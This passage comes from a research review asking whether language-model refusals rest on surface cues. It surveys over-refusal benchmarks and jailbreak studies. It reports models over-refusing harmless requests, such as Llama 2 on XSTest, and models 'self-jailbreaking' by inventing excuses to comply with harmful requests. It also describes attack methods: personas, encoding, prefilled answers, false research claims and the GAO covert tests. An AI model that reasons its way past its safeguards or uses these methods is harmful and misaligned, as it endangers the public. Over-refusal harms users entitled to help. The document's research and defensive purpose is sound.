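Developers have had many chances to train toward these tests. XSTest has been public since 2023, and *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) made it one of five benchmarks in a standard safety evaluation. Stanford's AIMS catalog, which has results for 81 models, now marks XSTest as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from training on XSTest's prompts or close imitations of them.

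Such training may be legitimate. Harmless requests in alarming words are the exceptions that should make a model rely less on those words, and a model that learns from them may pay more attention to a request's purpose. But it may also learn a longer list of cues. For example, it might refuse requests that contain "kill" unless a word about software follows. BERT seems to have picked up a new shortcut in a similar way from HANS-like examples. Llama 3 70B's results on XSTest and OR-Bench are consistent with the same problem, although OR-Bench's prompts are also more ambiguous than XSTest's.

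If false refusals fall while refusals of harmful requests hold steady, the model must be distinguishing requests that it used to confuse, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo just became more permissive. But the harmful requests in these tests are mostly explicit, so steady refusals don't show that the model would recognize a harmful purpose in mild language, such as Golchin and Wetter's rewordings.

New pairs of prompts would be more informative if they used alarming words that don't appear in XSTest or OR-Bench and were kept private until after testing. A model that has learned to judge a request's purpose should do about as well on the new pairs as on the old ones, while one that has memorized exceptions should go back to refusing the harmless prompt in each pair.

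## Whether a jailbreak shows a shortcut or a general weakness to attack

Rewording tests change a request in ways that researchers choose in advance, whereas a jailbreak attacker often keeps changing the input until the model complies. A successful jailbreak may mean that the model refuses based on surface cues, as many people conclude, or that it follows a sound rule on almost every input and fails only on rare ones that the attacker searched for.

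These explanations predict different failures. A model that relies on a shortcut should fail on requests that happen to lack the cue, even when the user isn't attempting a jailbreak, and those requests should share a feature, such as mild wording. A model that is only vulnerable to attack should almost never fail by accident, and the inputs that make it fail may have nothing in common.

An attacker who tries many variants of a request can find even very rare failures. Suppose a model wrongly answers one in 1,000 variants of a harmful request. Ordinary users would hardly notice, but someone who tried 1,000 random variants would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of succeeding at least once. A jailbreak that took thousands of attempts is therefore weak evidence about the rule a model normally follows. Golchin and Wetter's rewordings are better evidence because most of them worked the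 first time, though they changed the setting of the requests as well as the words.

### Fragile features in images

Research on image classifiers suggests that the two explanations can overlap. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced these errors to real patterns in the data that are useful for classification but fragile.

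Their definitions are for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f gives each image x a number, and

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) that an attacker can reach

where δ is any change the attacker may make. Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.5 and an attacker's changes can lower this by 0.8. Under attack it scores −0.3, so it now points to the wrong label. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such a feature, because the loss depends only on how useful the feature is on unaltered images.

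To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to training images so that an ordinary classifier assigned them to a different class. They then labeled each image with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". The new labels looked wrong to people, yet a classifier trained on these images and labels did well on unaltered, correctly labeled test images. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help identify the class in ordinary images.

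In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant classifier used. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that was much harder to attack than usual. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary classifier's features instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance to attack. Much of the weakness therefore came from the data, as with SNLI.

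If an attacker may reword a request without changing its purpose, alarming words fit the definition of a fragile feature, because they help identify harmful requests in typical safety data and rewording can remove them. How much trouble a fragile feature causes in ordinary use depends on how often ordinary inputs break it. Ordinary photographs don't contain the invisible patterns that fool image classifiers, but a person can easily make a harmful request in mild language without meaning to trick a model.

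Some adversarial examples do not exploit fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had built such examples, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some fragile features are entangled with robust features, while others are artifacts of the dataset. The artifacts most closely resemble the cues in SNLI, but a successful attack does not show which kind of weakness it exploited.

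### Two causes of jailbreaks

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of language model jailbreaks. One, which they call "competing objectives", is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can make these goals conflict. For example, the attacker may add harmless-looking instructions that a refusal would violate. Many role-play jailbreaks work partly this way.

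The other cause is "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow requests in a form, such as encoded text, in which it never learned to refuse them.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both now long out of date. They tested 32 harmful requests based on the developers' red-teaming and 317 others. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from red-teaming. They counted any answer on the harmful topic as a success, whatever its quality.

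Wei and colleagues' controls are more informative than their success rates. One attack imposed rules that made it hard for GPT-4 to phrase a refusal. When they reversed the rules but kept the format, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers. The attack evidently worked because of what the rules demanded, since the format alone had no such effect.

The inference classifiers had only one task, so they have no real counterpart to competing objectives. When a jailbreak exploits competing objectives, the request may contain every alarming word in the training data, and the model may have classified it correctly, but another goal outweighs refusal.

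Mismatched generalization is much more like a shortcut. A model that refuses plain requests but answers the same requests in another form has learned a rule that worked on its safety data and fails elsewhere. Wei and colleagues count replacing sensitive words with synonyms as an example, and many rewording tests do the same. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes mismatched generalization to overfitting, since safety training uses relatively little data.

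A model can fail on encoded text without relying on a surface cue. It may not have worked out what the text means by the time it begins to answer, and so may have no judgment of harm to act on. Wei and colleagues found that the attack worked better when the answer was encoded too. They infer that the model's own partly decoded words help trigger a refusal, so the model may recognize some requests only after it has begun writing.

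Jailbreaks also differ from adversarial images because people can usually read them and one method often works on many requests. Isolated blind spots are therefore a poor explanation for most jailbreaks. But either cause could produce a widespread weakness, so researchers need to find out what the model had recognized when it complied.

### Whether the model recognized the harm

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this recognition of harm in the activations of chat models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found was not a clear measure of it, because that direction could reflect the decision to refuse, the harm in the request, or both.

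Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations slightly later, after the markers that separate the request from the model's answer. They had noticed that removing those markers made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that the decision to refuse might form there.

At each place, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model had wrongly answered were closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it had wrongly refused were closer to the harmless average. After the markers, the mistakes were closer to the average for requests that had received the same response, whether an answer or a refusal. The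 activations at the end of the request therefore often reflected whether the request was harmful even when the model responded wrongly.

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, taken at the end of the request. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between this direction and the refusal direction, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

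Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

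They then measured both signals for jailbreaks that used persuasion, prompt templates or character strings added to the request. The refusal signal was generally low, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some of the jailbreaks. A detector they built from Qwen2's harmfulness signal identified 75% of the persuasion prompts as harmful, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. By this measure, Qwen2 represented the harm internally in those prompts but not in the remaining quarter.

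Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the signals depend on the type of attack. They studied successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B and took these measurements before the model began to answer:

| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | present | suppressed |
| Rewriting the request | suppressed | present |
| Hiding the request in computer code | suppressed | suppressed |

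The harmfulness signal returned while the model was writing its answer, strongly for personas and rewritten requests and more weakly for code. Chua and colleagues suggest that by then it was too late to change the response. A model may therefore detect harm in its own answer after failing to detect it in the request.

Jailbreaks that rewrote the request succeeded even though the refusal signal was present, at least in the late layer that Chua and colleagues measured. This result conflicts with a more general statement in *HARC* that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

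### Reading judgments from activations

The harmfulness direction might depend on surface cues. Chua and colleagues computed theirs from 300 harmful requests in AdvBench and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. AdvBench is full of alarming words, so some of the difference probably reflects vocabulary. A word detector could produce the pattern in the table, because a persona can leave a request's wording intact, while rewriting changes it and code may hide it.

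Zhao and colleagues' results are evidence that models' internal representation of harmfulness does more than detect alarming words. Harmless requests that models wrongly refuse usually contain such words, but in their experiments the activations for these requests were closer to the harmless group than to the harmful one. Computing the harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless requests with matched vocabulary would be a stronger test.

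Zhao and colleagues call the position of a model's activations its "belief" about a request. The position shows only that the activations were closer to one group's average than to the other's. A model can carry information that doesn't affect its answer. Changing the activations and observing the behavior gives stronger evidence of an effect, but a large enough change can affect behavior merely by disrupting the model.

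Kwon measured this problem in jailbreaks that supply the beginning of an answer. Restoring the harmfulness signal raised refusal rates in two models by 34 and 17 percentage points more than a random change of the same size did. But random changes accounted for a third to a half of the total effect. Replacing all the activations at a given point restored refusal completely, even when the new activations came from a harmless request. The harmfulness signal therefore had some influence, but much less than the complete restoration suggested.

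The question about whether a request could cause harm has a weakness too. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post about the study, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as refusing. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may simply make words associated with refusal, such as "No", more likely. If so, the "No" answers are not evidence that the model's judgment stayed the same. This doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction, which changed "No" to "Certainly".

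The choice of layer and token can also change the conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned around the 12th layer and separated clearly only in late layers. When measuring during the answer, Chua and colleagues used the token where each type of attack had its strongest signal, which makes recognition look stronger than it would at a typical token. They also computed the harmfulness direction for these measurements from harmful answers, so dangerous content might activate it even if the model did not represent the answer as something to avoid.

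### Reasoning that ends in compliance

Models that write out their reasoning provide evidence that does not depend on activations. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models that developers had trained further on mathematics, science or code. They gave the models 313 openly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with no attempt to trick them. Attack success rates were below 5% before the further training and between 60% and 95% after it.

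Some of the models reasoned their way into complying with harmful requests. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, a model might assume that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defenses, though nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this "self-jailbreaking" and found it in 20–60% of the cases where the model complied, depending on the model. They used GPT-5 to identify it, and its labels agreed well with their own on 250 examples.

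In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the models correctly stated in their reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked them directly whether the StrongREJECT requests were safe, the models answered "unsafe" 95–99% of the time. Those answers are weaker evidence than they appear, because all the requests were harmful. The written reasoning is more persuasive, but openly harmful requests do not test whether a model would recognize harm without alarming words.

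Yong and Bach then examined one of these models, s1.1-7B, more closely. As it wrote a self-jailbreaking sentence, its activations moved toward compliance and away from a direction for perceived harm. To check that the sentence caused the shift, they went back and had the model write a different sentence at the same point, one that did not excuse the request. The average changes over 102 examples were:

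| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The model refused more often when the perceived-harm signal was raised again after the self-jailbreaking sentence. This suggests that the excuses weakened the recognition of harm that might have led to a refusal, and didn't just accompany a decision to comply. Mythos 5's poor reasons for treating real targets as simulated may have had a similar effect, though nobody has shown this.

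The size of the increase in harmful answers should be treated with some caution. Yong and Bach set the threshold for harmful answers at 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), so fairly mild answers could count. They also fixed the length of the reasoning at 500 tokens, which may not match how people normally use these models. Self-jailbreaking also explains only part of the increase.

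Neither explanation of jailbreaks fits these failures well, because nobody had searched for an input that would defeat the models, and the requests contained alarming words. The training data for s1.1 contained none of the common excuses, so the model had not copied them from there. Adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to its 1,000 training examples raised the model's refusal rate on harmful requests to over 95%, while its reasoning scores held up. About 37% of the retrained model's safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse, but the excuses no longer led it to comply.

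### When the purpose is hidden

A model with a sound rule can also fail because someone has lied to it. A pharmacist who fills a skillfully forged prescription may have followed the right procedure, and so may a model that believes a plausible lie about a user's purpose.

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by asking for help planning attacks on people and infrastructure. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the requests triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, deleted material or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these safeguards with "common" techniques, and in less than 12 hours each platform had provided information that GAO judged sufficient for planning an attack. According to GAO, the information was not new, but the platforms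 combined it within hours instead of weeks or months.

These tests may be examples of deception about purpose, but GAO did not publish the techniques, so outsiders cannot tell whether the investigators gave a false purpose or whether the models believed it. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users with limited knowledge of AI. When their prepared requests failed on all four platforms, they improvised. The safeguards' responses show that each platform detected danger at some point.

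Another detail suggests that the purpose may have been hard to see in single messages. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and found three that fell short of its policy. OpenAI made this count by its own standard, but if it is roughly right, ChatGPT could respond acceptably to more than 99% of messages and still supply the parts of a dangerous plan. The failure would then be that it didn't connect the parts, which need not contain alarming words.

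The tests cannot provide failure rates. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that the investigators ran the experiment once on each platform. The companies say they have since improved their safeguards.

A model may also be using a shortcut when it accepts a user's stated reason for a request. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* mentions attackers who say that a request is for education or research, and classifies this as a case of competing objectives because the claim appeals to the model's helpfulness. The claim might instead persuade the model that the user is innocent, or its wording might act as a surface cue for compliance. Researchers could keep the wording and vary how believable the story is. When the story makes no sense, compliance should fall if the model weighs the evidence but stay about the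 same if it follows the cue.

### Sorting the failures

The evidence suggests at least four ways for a model to give a harmful answer:

| What happened | Example | Resemblance to the classifiers' shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not recognize the harm | Rewritten requests in Chua and colleagues' study | Close, if a careful reader would have recognized it |
| The model recognized the harm, but this did not trigger a refusal | Some jailbreaks in Zhao and colleagues' study | Partial; depends on what normally triggers refusal |
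| The model recognized the harm, but its reasoning overrode the refusal | Self-jailbreaking in Yong and Bach's study | Weak |
| The user deceived the model about the purpose | Possibly the tests by GAO | None, if the deception was convincing |

One jailbreak can belong in more than one row. For instance, a false claim about research might start a chain of reasoning that overrides a refusal.

The comparison with text classifiers clearly fits only failures to recognize harm, and even these can have causes other than shortcuts. A model may be unable to decode a message, or a request may give too little evidence of its purpose for anyone to judge it.

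Cases where the model recognized the harm but did not refuse are harder to classify, because a shortcut could control the model's behavior even when its judgment is right. BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge to reject the overlap rule but followed it anyway. A safety-trained model might similarly represent harm correctly while its refusals depend on whether a request looks like the harmful requests in its training data. That rule would still be a shortcut, because it would fail on harmful requests that don't resemble those examples and on harmless requests that do.

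In Zhao and colleagues' study, models answered some harmful requests that they had internally grouped with other harmful requests. These were straightforward instructions with no jailbreak, so no attack was needed for the models to recognize harm and still comply. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with added alarming words suggests that something besides the harm in a request affects whether Qwen3.5-4B refuses.

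Other failures of this kind probably come from competing objectives. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, reversing the rules stopped GPT-4's failures, and it would not have done so if a missing cue had caused them.

Researchers could use the same idea to sort new jailbreaks. They would keep the harmful request word for word and surround it with either neutral text or instructions that discourage refusal, matching the two for length and format. If neutral text stops the model from refusing, its refusals probably depend on how a request is presented. If only the instructions work, competing objectives are the better explanation. Researchers should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the complete prompt is harmful, and ask the same about matched harmless prompts.

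## Whether safety behavior holds up better in larger models

Larger BERT-like models relied less on word overlap than BERT did when researchers fine-tuned them on the same data. If refusal follows the same pattern, larger assistants should depend less on alarming words, and they might also be harder to jailbreak. Most of the evidence on scale concerns jailbreaks, because many groups measure attack success and few test how models of different sizes respond to reworded requests. But an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to how a model recognizes harm. For example, the developer may have put a filter in front of the model, or the model may be too weak to give a useful answer.

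### Changing only the size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues came closest to varying model size alone. They fine-tuned pretrained models from two open families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), to sort text into two classes. The six tasks included detecting spam, telling good film reviews from bad ones, and judging harmlessness on examples from Bai and colleagues' preference data. Each model learned a task from 20,000 examples.

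The researchers then added a short string to each input, usually one they had found by searching for strings that would make the model err. They counted only inputs the model had classified correctly without the string, so its ordinary mistakes did not make it look easier to attack.

Size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, the same attack worked better against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task about word length, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to attack on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

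The trend was cleaner on a seventh task, in which Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Every increase in size brought more resistance to attack. Unlike the classifiers, the chat models had received safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from it. That is plausible, but the researchers had no control over how the developer trained these models. The smallest model also refused only 56% of the requests before any attack, compared with 98% for the largest. The attack results counted only the requests each model had initially refused, so the models were not tested on the same requests.

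Howe and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly with adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of successful attacks. In each round they attacked the current classifier, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. Within five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but each round took so much more computing that they used more in total. This resembles the HANS result, where models with better pretraining learned more from a few exceptions.

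Larger models also seem to have learned a broader rule. During training, the added string always came at the end of the input. When Howe and colleagues placed it 90% of the way through, the larger Pythia models kept most of their resistance on the spam task, while the smaller ones benefited much less from their training. No model reliably resisted the string when it came at the beginning. The smaller models may have learned something close to a shortcut, such as giving less weight to the last few tokens. If so, the larger models still partly relied on it.

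None of this gave defenders the upper hand. For a model of a given size, the computing an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time grew more slowly than the computing the defender put into training:

attack computing ∝ (training computing)^s, with s < 1

If s were 0.5, a developer who did four times as much adversarial training would only double the effort an attack requires. The curves did shift in the defender's favor as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think that very large models could eventually take more effort to attack than to defend. But the largest model they trained this way has about 12 billion parameters, so this is a long extrapolation.

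### A target more capable than its attacker

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak other models by writing to them in ordinary language, as most human attackers do. They fine-tuned 22 open models to stop refusing requests, then used those models to attack 29 targets, ranging from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to OpenAI's o3. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red-teamers and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target.

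They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. More capable models were better attackers, and most were harder targets. What mattered for a given pair was the gap between the two scores:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(attack success rate) ≈ 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Here logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which maps values between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. The two constants describe the median trend across targets, and the formula gives an S-shaped curve. If an attacker scores 82% and its target 62%, the attack should succeed about 73% of the time. The predicted success rate falls to 31% if both score 82%, and to 7% if the attacker scores 62% and the target 82%.

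Resistance to jailbreaks therefore depends on both the target model and the attacker model. A target that scores 82% becomes more than four times as easy to break when an equally capable attacker replaces one that scores 62%. The target itself has not changed, including whatever rule it uses to recognize harmful requests.

The curve is also based on capability rather than size, and the developers of the most capable targets probably also did more safety work. It does hold beyond the models Panfilov and colleagues fitted it to, since the trend for the Qwen2.5 family predicted the results for closed reasoning models fairly well.

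Four early Llama models, all three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, noting that Llama 2 was known for refusing too much and that Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training.

Llama 2's false refusals on XSTest are also among the clearest signs of a model reacting to alarming words. A model that refuses at the first alarming word may be hard to jailbreak, because many attempts still contain one. A model can therefore resist attacks well while relying heavily on surface cues, and it could even become easier to break if it got better at judging intent.

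### Unwilling or unable

Some jailbreaks fail because the model does not interpret them correctly. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. It put 70 harmful questions to each model in 12 ways, one of which was to ask the question directly.

Model size had almost no relation to the average attack success rate (a rank correlation of +0.11, which could easily be due to chance). For two attacks that use meaningful text, the correlations were +0.44 and +0.50, so these attacks succeeded more often on larger models. Wang and colleagues think this is because larger models are better at following the instructions in such attacks.

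They also tested a 14-billion-parameter member of the Qwen3 family for comparison, and its results next to those of its smaller relatives show how much depends on the attack:

| Qwen3 model | Plain request | Long written prompt with a searched-for string | Written prompts varied by automatic search | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 35.7% | 41.4% | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| 1.7B | 24.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 50.4% |
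| 4B | 22.9% | 70.0% | 48.6% | 40.5% |
| 14B | 20.0% | 95.7% | 10.0% | 40.6% |

The largest model was the best at refusing plain requests. It was also the easiest to break with one of the elaborate attacks and the hardest to break with the other, so its average is a poor measure of how well it resists either one.

The clearest sign that a model can appear safe because it is weak comes from MobiLlama, a family of very small models. The version with half a billion parameters gave harmful answers to 52.9% of plain requests but to only 1.4% when the attacker led up to the request over several turns. It probably lost track of the longer conversations rather than detecting the attack, since it answered more than half of the openly harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also scored how relevant the models' answers were, and the families that seemed to resist elaborate attacks best had the lowest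 scores.

An attack success rate therefore combines two quantities:

attack success rate = share of requests the model tries to answer × share of those attempts that give a harmful answer

Suppose a small model tries to answer 60% of harmful requests but manages a harmful answer in only 30% of those attempts. Its attack success rate is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. A larger model tries to answer only 30% of the requests, but 90% of its attempts succeed, so its attack success rate is 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. The larger model refuses far more often and still has the worse score. Attack success rate matters most for judging the risk of misuse, but the rate at which each model tries to answer is more useful for studying how it decides what to refuse. Many studies do not report that rate.

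Training mattered more than size. Models trained only on demonstrations were usually 10–40% more robust than versions of the same model also trained with direct preference optimization. With MiniCPM-2B, for example, the extra stage raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 18.6% to 45.7%. Models trained on more text refused plain requests more reliably, but they were no more robust to the more advanced attacks.

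### Tests of commercial products

Companies seldom publish the size of their leading models, so tests of these models can relate safety only to capability or release date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of such tests. The Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, in every system it examined.

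Some systems had become much harder to jailbreak. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak one system for questions about biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. The Institute attributes such progress mainly to developers' work on defenses, including separate monitoring models. Simple, widely known attacks still worked on other recent systems. In the Institute's comparison, capability, as measured by scores on a science exam, explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attacks from a public competition (R² = 0.097).

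Differences between the studies could explain why that result seems to contradict Panfilov and colleagues, whose curve for target capability had an R² of 0.83. They left out the four Llama models with unusual safety training, and their targets covered a huge range of capability. Leading systems are closer together in capability, so differences in safety work can easily hide the trend among them. In addition, the competition's attackers were people, who can invent new approaches, whereas Panfilov and colleagues' attackers followed four fixed methods.

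The cost of breaking a model is similarly uneven. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically assembled prompts against four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every field tested, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost over $14,000. Scale can't easily explain a difference of more than two hundredfold between models of the same generation. FAR.AI's explanation is that some developers had not installed defenses that their competitors already used.

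The security company Gray Swan publishes more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it updates as new models appear. In early December 2026, the tracker put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would obtain help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. In Gray Swan's public competition in November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

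These rates are low, but attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra in 100 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.014)^100 ≈ 76%

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts against Astra and about 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent. If all the successes came from a few weak spots, repeating an attempt elsewhere would achieve nothing, while an attacker who learned from each failure would do better than the formula predicts. A single method can also change the success rate greatly, as when testers supplied the start of Kimi K3.1 Pro's answers. So a system can refuse 98.6% of attempts and still fail against most people who persist. Neither the refusal rate nor the success rate over repeated attempts shows whether the system relied on the wording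 of requests.

### What else changes as models grow

More capable models usually also get more safety training, so comparing generations cannot separate the effects of the two. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had also changed its methods at every stage from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. It also trained the model to refuse more often for users it has flagged as possibly high risk, so identical requests can get different responses. If Astra resists attacks better than its predecessor, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement would have come from capability alone.

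Newer models also tend to reason for longer before they answer. Panfilov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and others in which attacks succeeded less often as the target model used more compute to reason. The extra reasoning may let the model work out the purpose of a disguised request or check the request against a written policy. But reasoning can also lead a model to help with requests it has already identified as harmful, as happened with Yong and Bach's models. Comparing a large model that reasons at length with a small one that answers at once would mix the effect of size with the effect of reasoning, so a fair test of size would give both the same opportunity to reason.

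Outside filters are the biggest problem for anyone studying surface cues, because FAR.AI's prices cover every defense between the attacker and a harmful answer, including filters on prompts and answers and monitors that read the model's reasoning. A filter might block a request because of its vocabulary even though the assistant would have handled it correctly, or it might catch a harmful answer that an attacker got the assistant to write. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a more capable assistant can be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that its weaker monitor cannot. In that case, the product's safety depends on the gap in capability between the two models, so a larger assistant can make the product less safe.

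### Rewording tests at several sizes

Attack success is at best indirect evidence about surface cues, since it depends on the attacker, the filters and the model's ability to answer. A more direct test is to change the wording of requests and measure refusal at each model size. Zhang and colleagues did this with five Qwen3.5 models, all with reasoning switched off. They replaced the most alarming word in harmful requests and an alarming word in harmless requests that most of the models had refused. They also added an unrelated alarming word to the end of harmful requests that all the models sometimes answered.

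| Qwen3.5 model | Harmful requests: fall in refusal after replacing a word | Harmless requests: original refusal rate | Harmless requests: fall in refusal after replacing a word | Harmful requests: rise in refusal after adding a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 15.7 points | 33.1% | 14.5 points | 10 points |
| 2B | 19.5 points | 62.9% | 24.6 points | 38 points |
| 4B | 11.4 points | 92.9% | 27.8 points | 37 points |
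| 9B | 9.1 points | 93.7% | 23.2 points | 46 points |
| 27B | 7.6 points | 89.7% | 28.7 points | 49 points |

The results for harmful requests support the view that larger models depend less on cues. Without the alarming word, refusals fell less than half as much in the largest model as in the model with 2 billion parameters, presumably because the largest model could recognize the harm from the rest of the request.

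The other results do not support it. The larger models initially refused far more of the harmless requests, and replacing a single word lowered their refusal rate by at least as many percentage points as it did in the smallest model. The share of original refusals removed did fall, from 44% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. Sensitivity to an added word grew with model size by any measure.

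The effect grew even though the larger models were much better at noticing that the word did not belong. When Zhang and colleagues asked in a separate conversation which word someone had inserted by accident, the 2-billion-parameter model confidently identified it in only 6 of 130 requests, while the largest did so in 127 of 129. One explanation is that larger models more readily treat an added word as part of what the user wants, as the 4-billion-parameter model did with harmless requests. They would then be misinterpreting the request rather than reacting to a word without understanding it, but the refusals would be the same.

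In this family, larger models seem better at noticing harm when the alarming word is missing, but the word still causes refusals when it is present. This pattern might well arise if developers worry more about harmful answers than about false refusals, because their training would correct harmful answers more thoroughly.

These figures need some caution. A language model that had no part in the rewriting judged that only 58% of the reworded harmful requests and a third of the reworded harmless ones still asked for the same thing. A second, more lenient judge accepted 71% and 53%, respectively. Among the rewordings the first judge accepted, replacing the word lowered refusal rates by only 1 to 11 percentage points for harmful requests and 5 to 19 for harmless ones, across all eight models in the study. Each model's harmful requests were also ones it had already refused, so the five models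 did not answer exactly the same set.

Guard models provide a second direct comparison, because the cue is an inserted refusal sentence that leaves the harmful content unchanged. *When Refusal Looks Safe* tests two sizes of guard from each of three families. Averaged over two datasets and three positions for the inserted sentence, the smaller guard in each family failed more often than the larger one, by 6.3, 7.5 and 7.0 percentage points. Size helped, but training data could matter more. With the refusal at the start of the answer, WildGuard failed far more often than the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has less than a tenth as many parameters.

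False refusals by finished assistants show no steady trend with size. *FalseReject* (2025) found that Llama-3.2-1B complied with 78.43% of harmless requests that seem unsafe, compared with 56.28% for Llama-3.1-405B. The smaller model may have been less likely to refuse requests of any kind. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which had models answer as people from various social groups, false refusals depended more on the choice of model than on its size. They had almost disappeared from the latest Llama models but had increased in the Gemma family, where a 9-billion-parameter model refused 13.18% of the prompts in one task.

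Differences in how well models understand requests can distort the results of rewording tests as well as jailbreak tests. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) found that smaller models refused harmful requests in verse more often than larger ones, perhaps because they could not understand the requests. Testers could check this by asking each model to restate each request in plain words and comparing refusal rates only on the requests that every model restates correctly.

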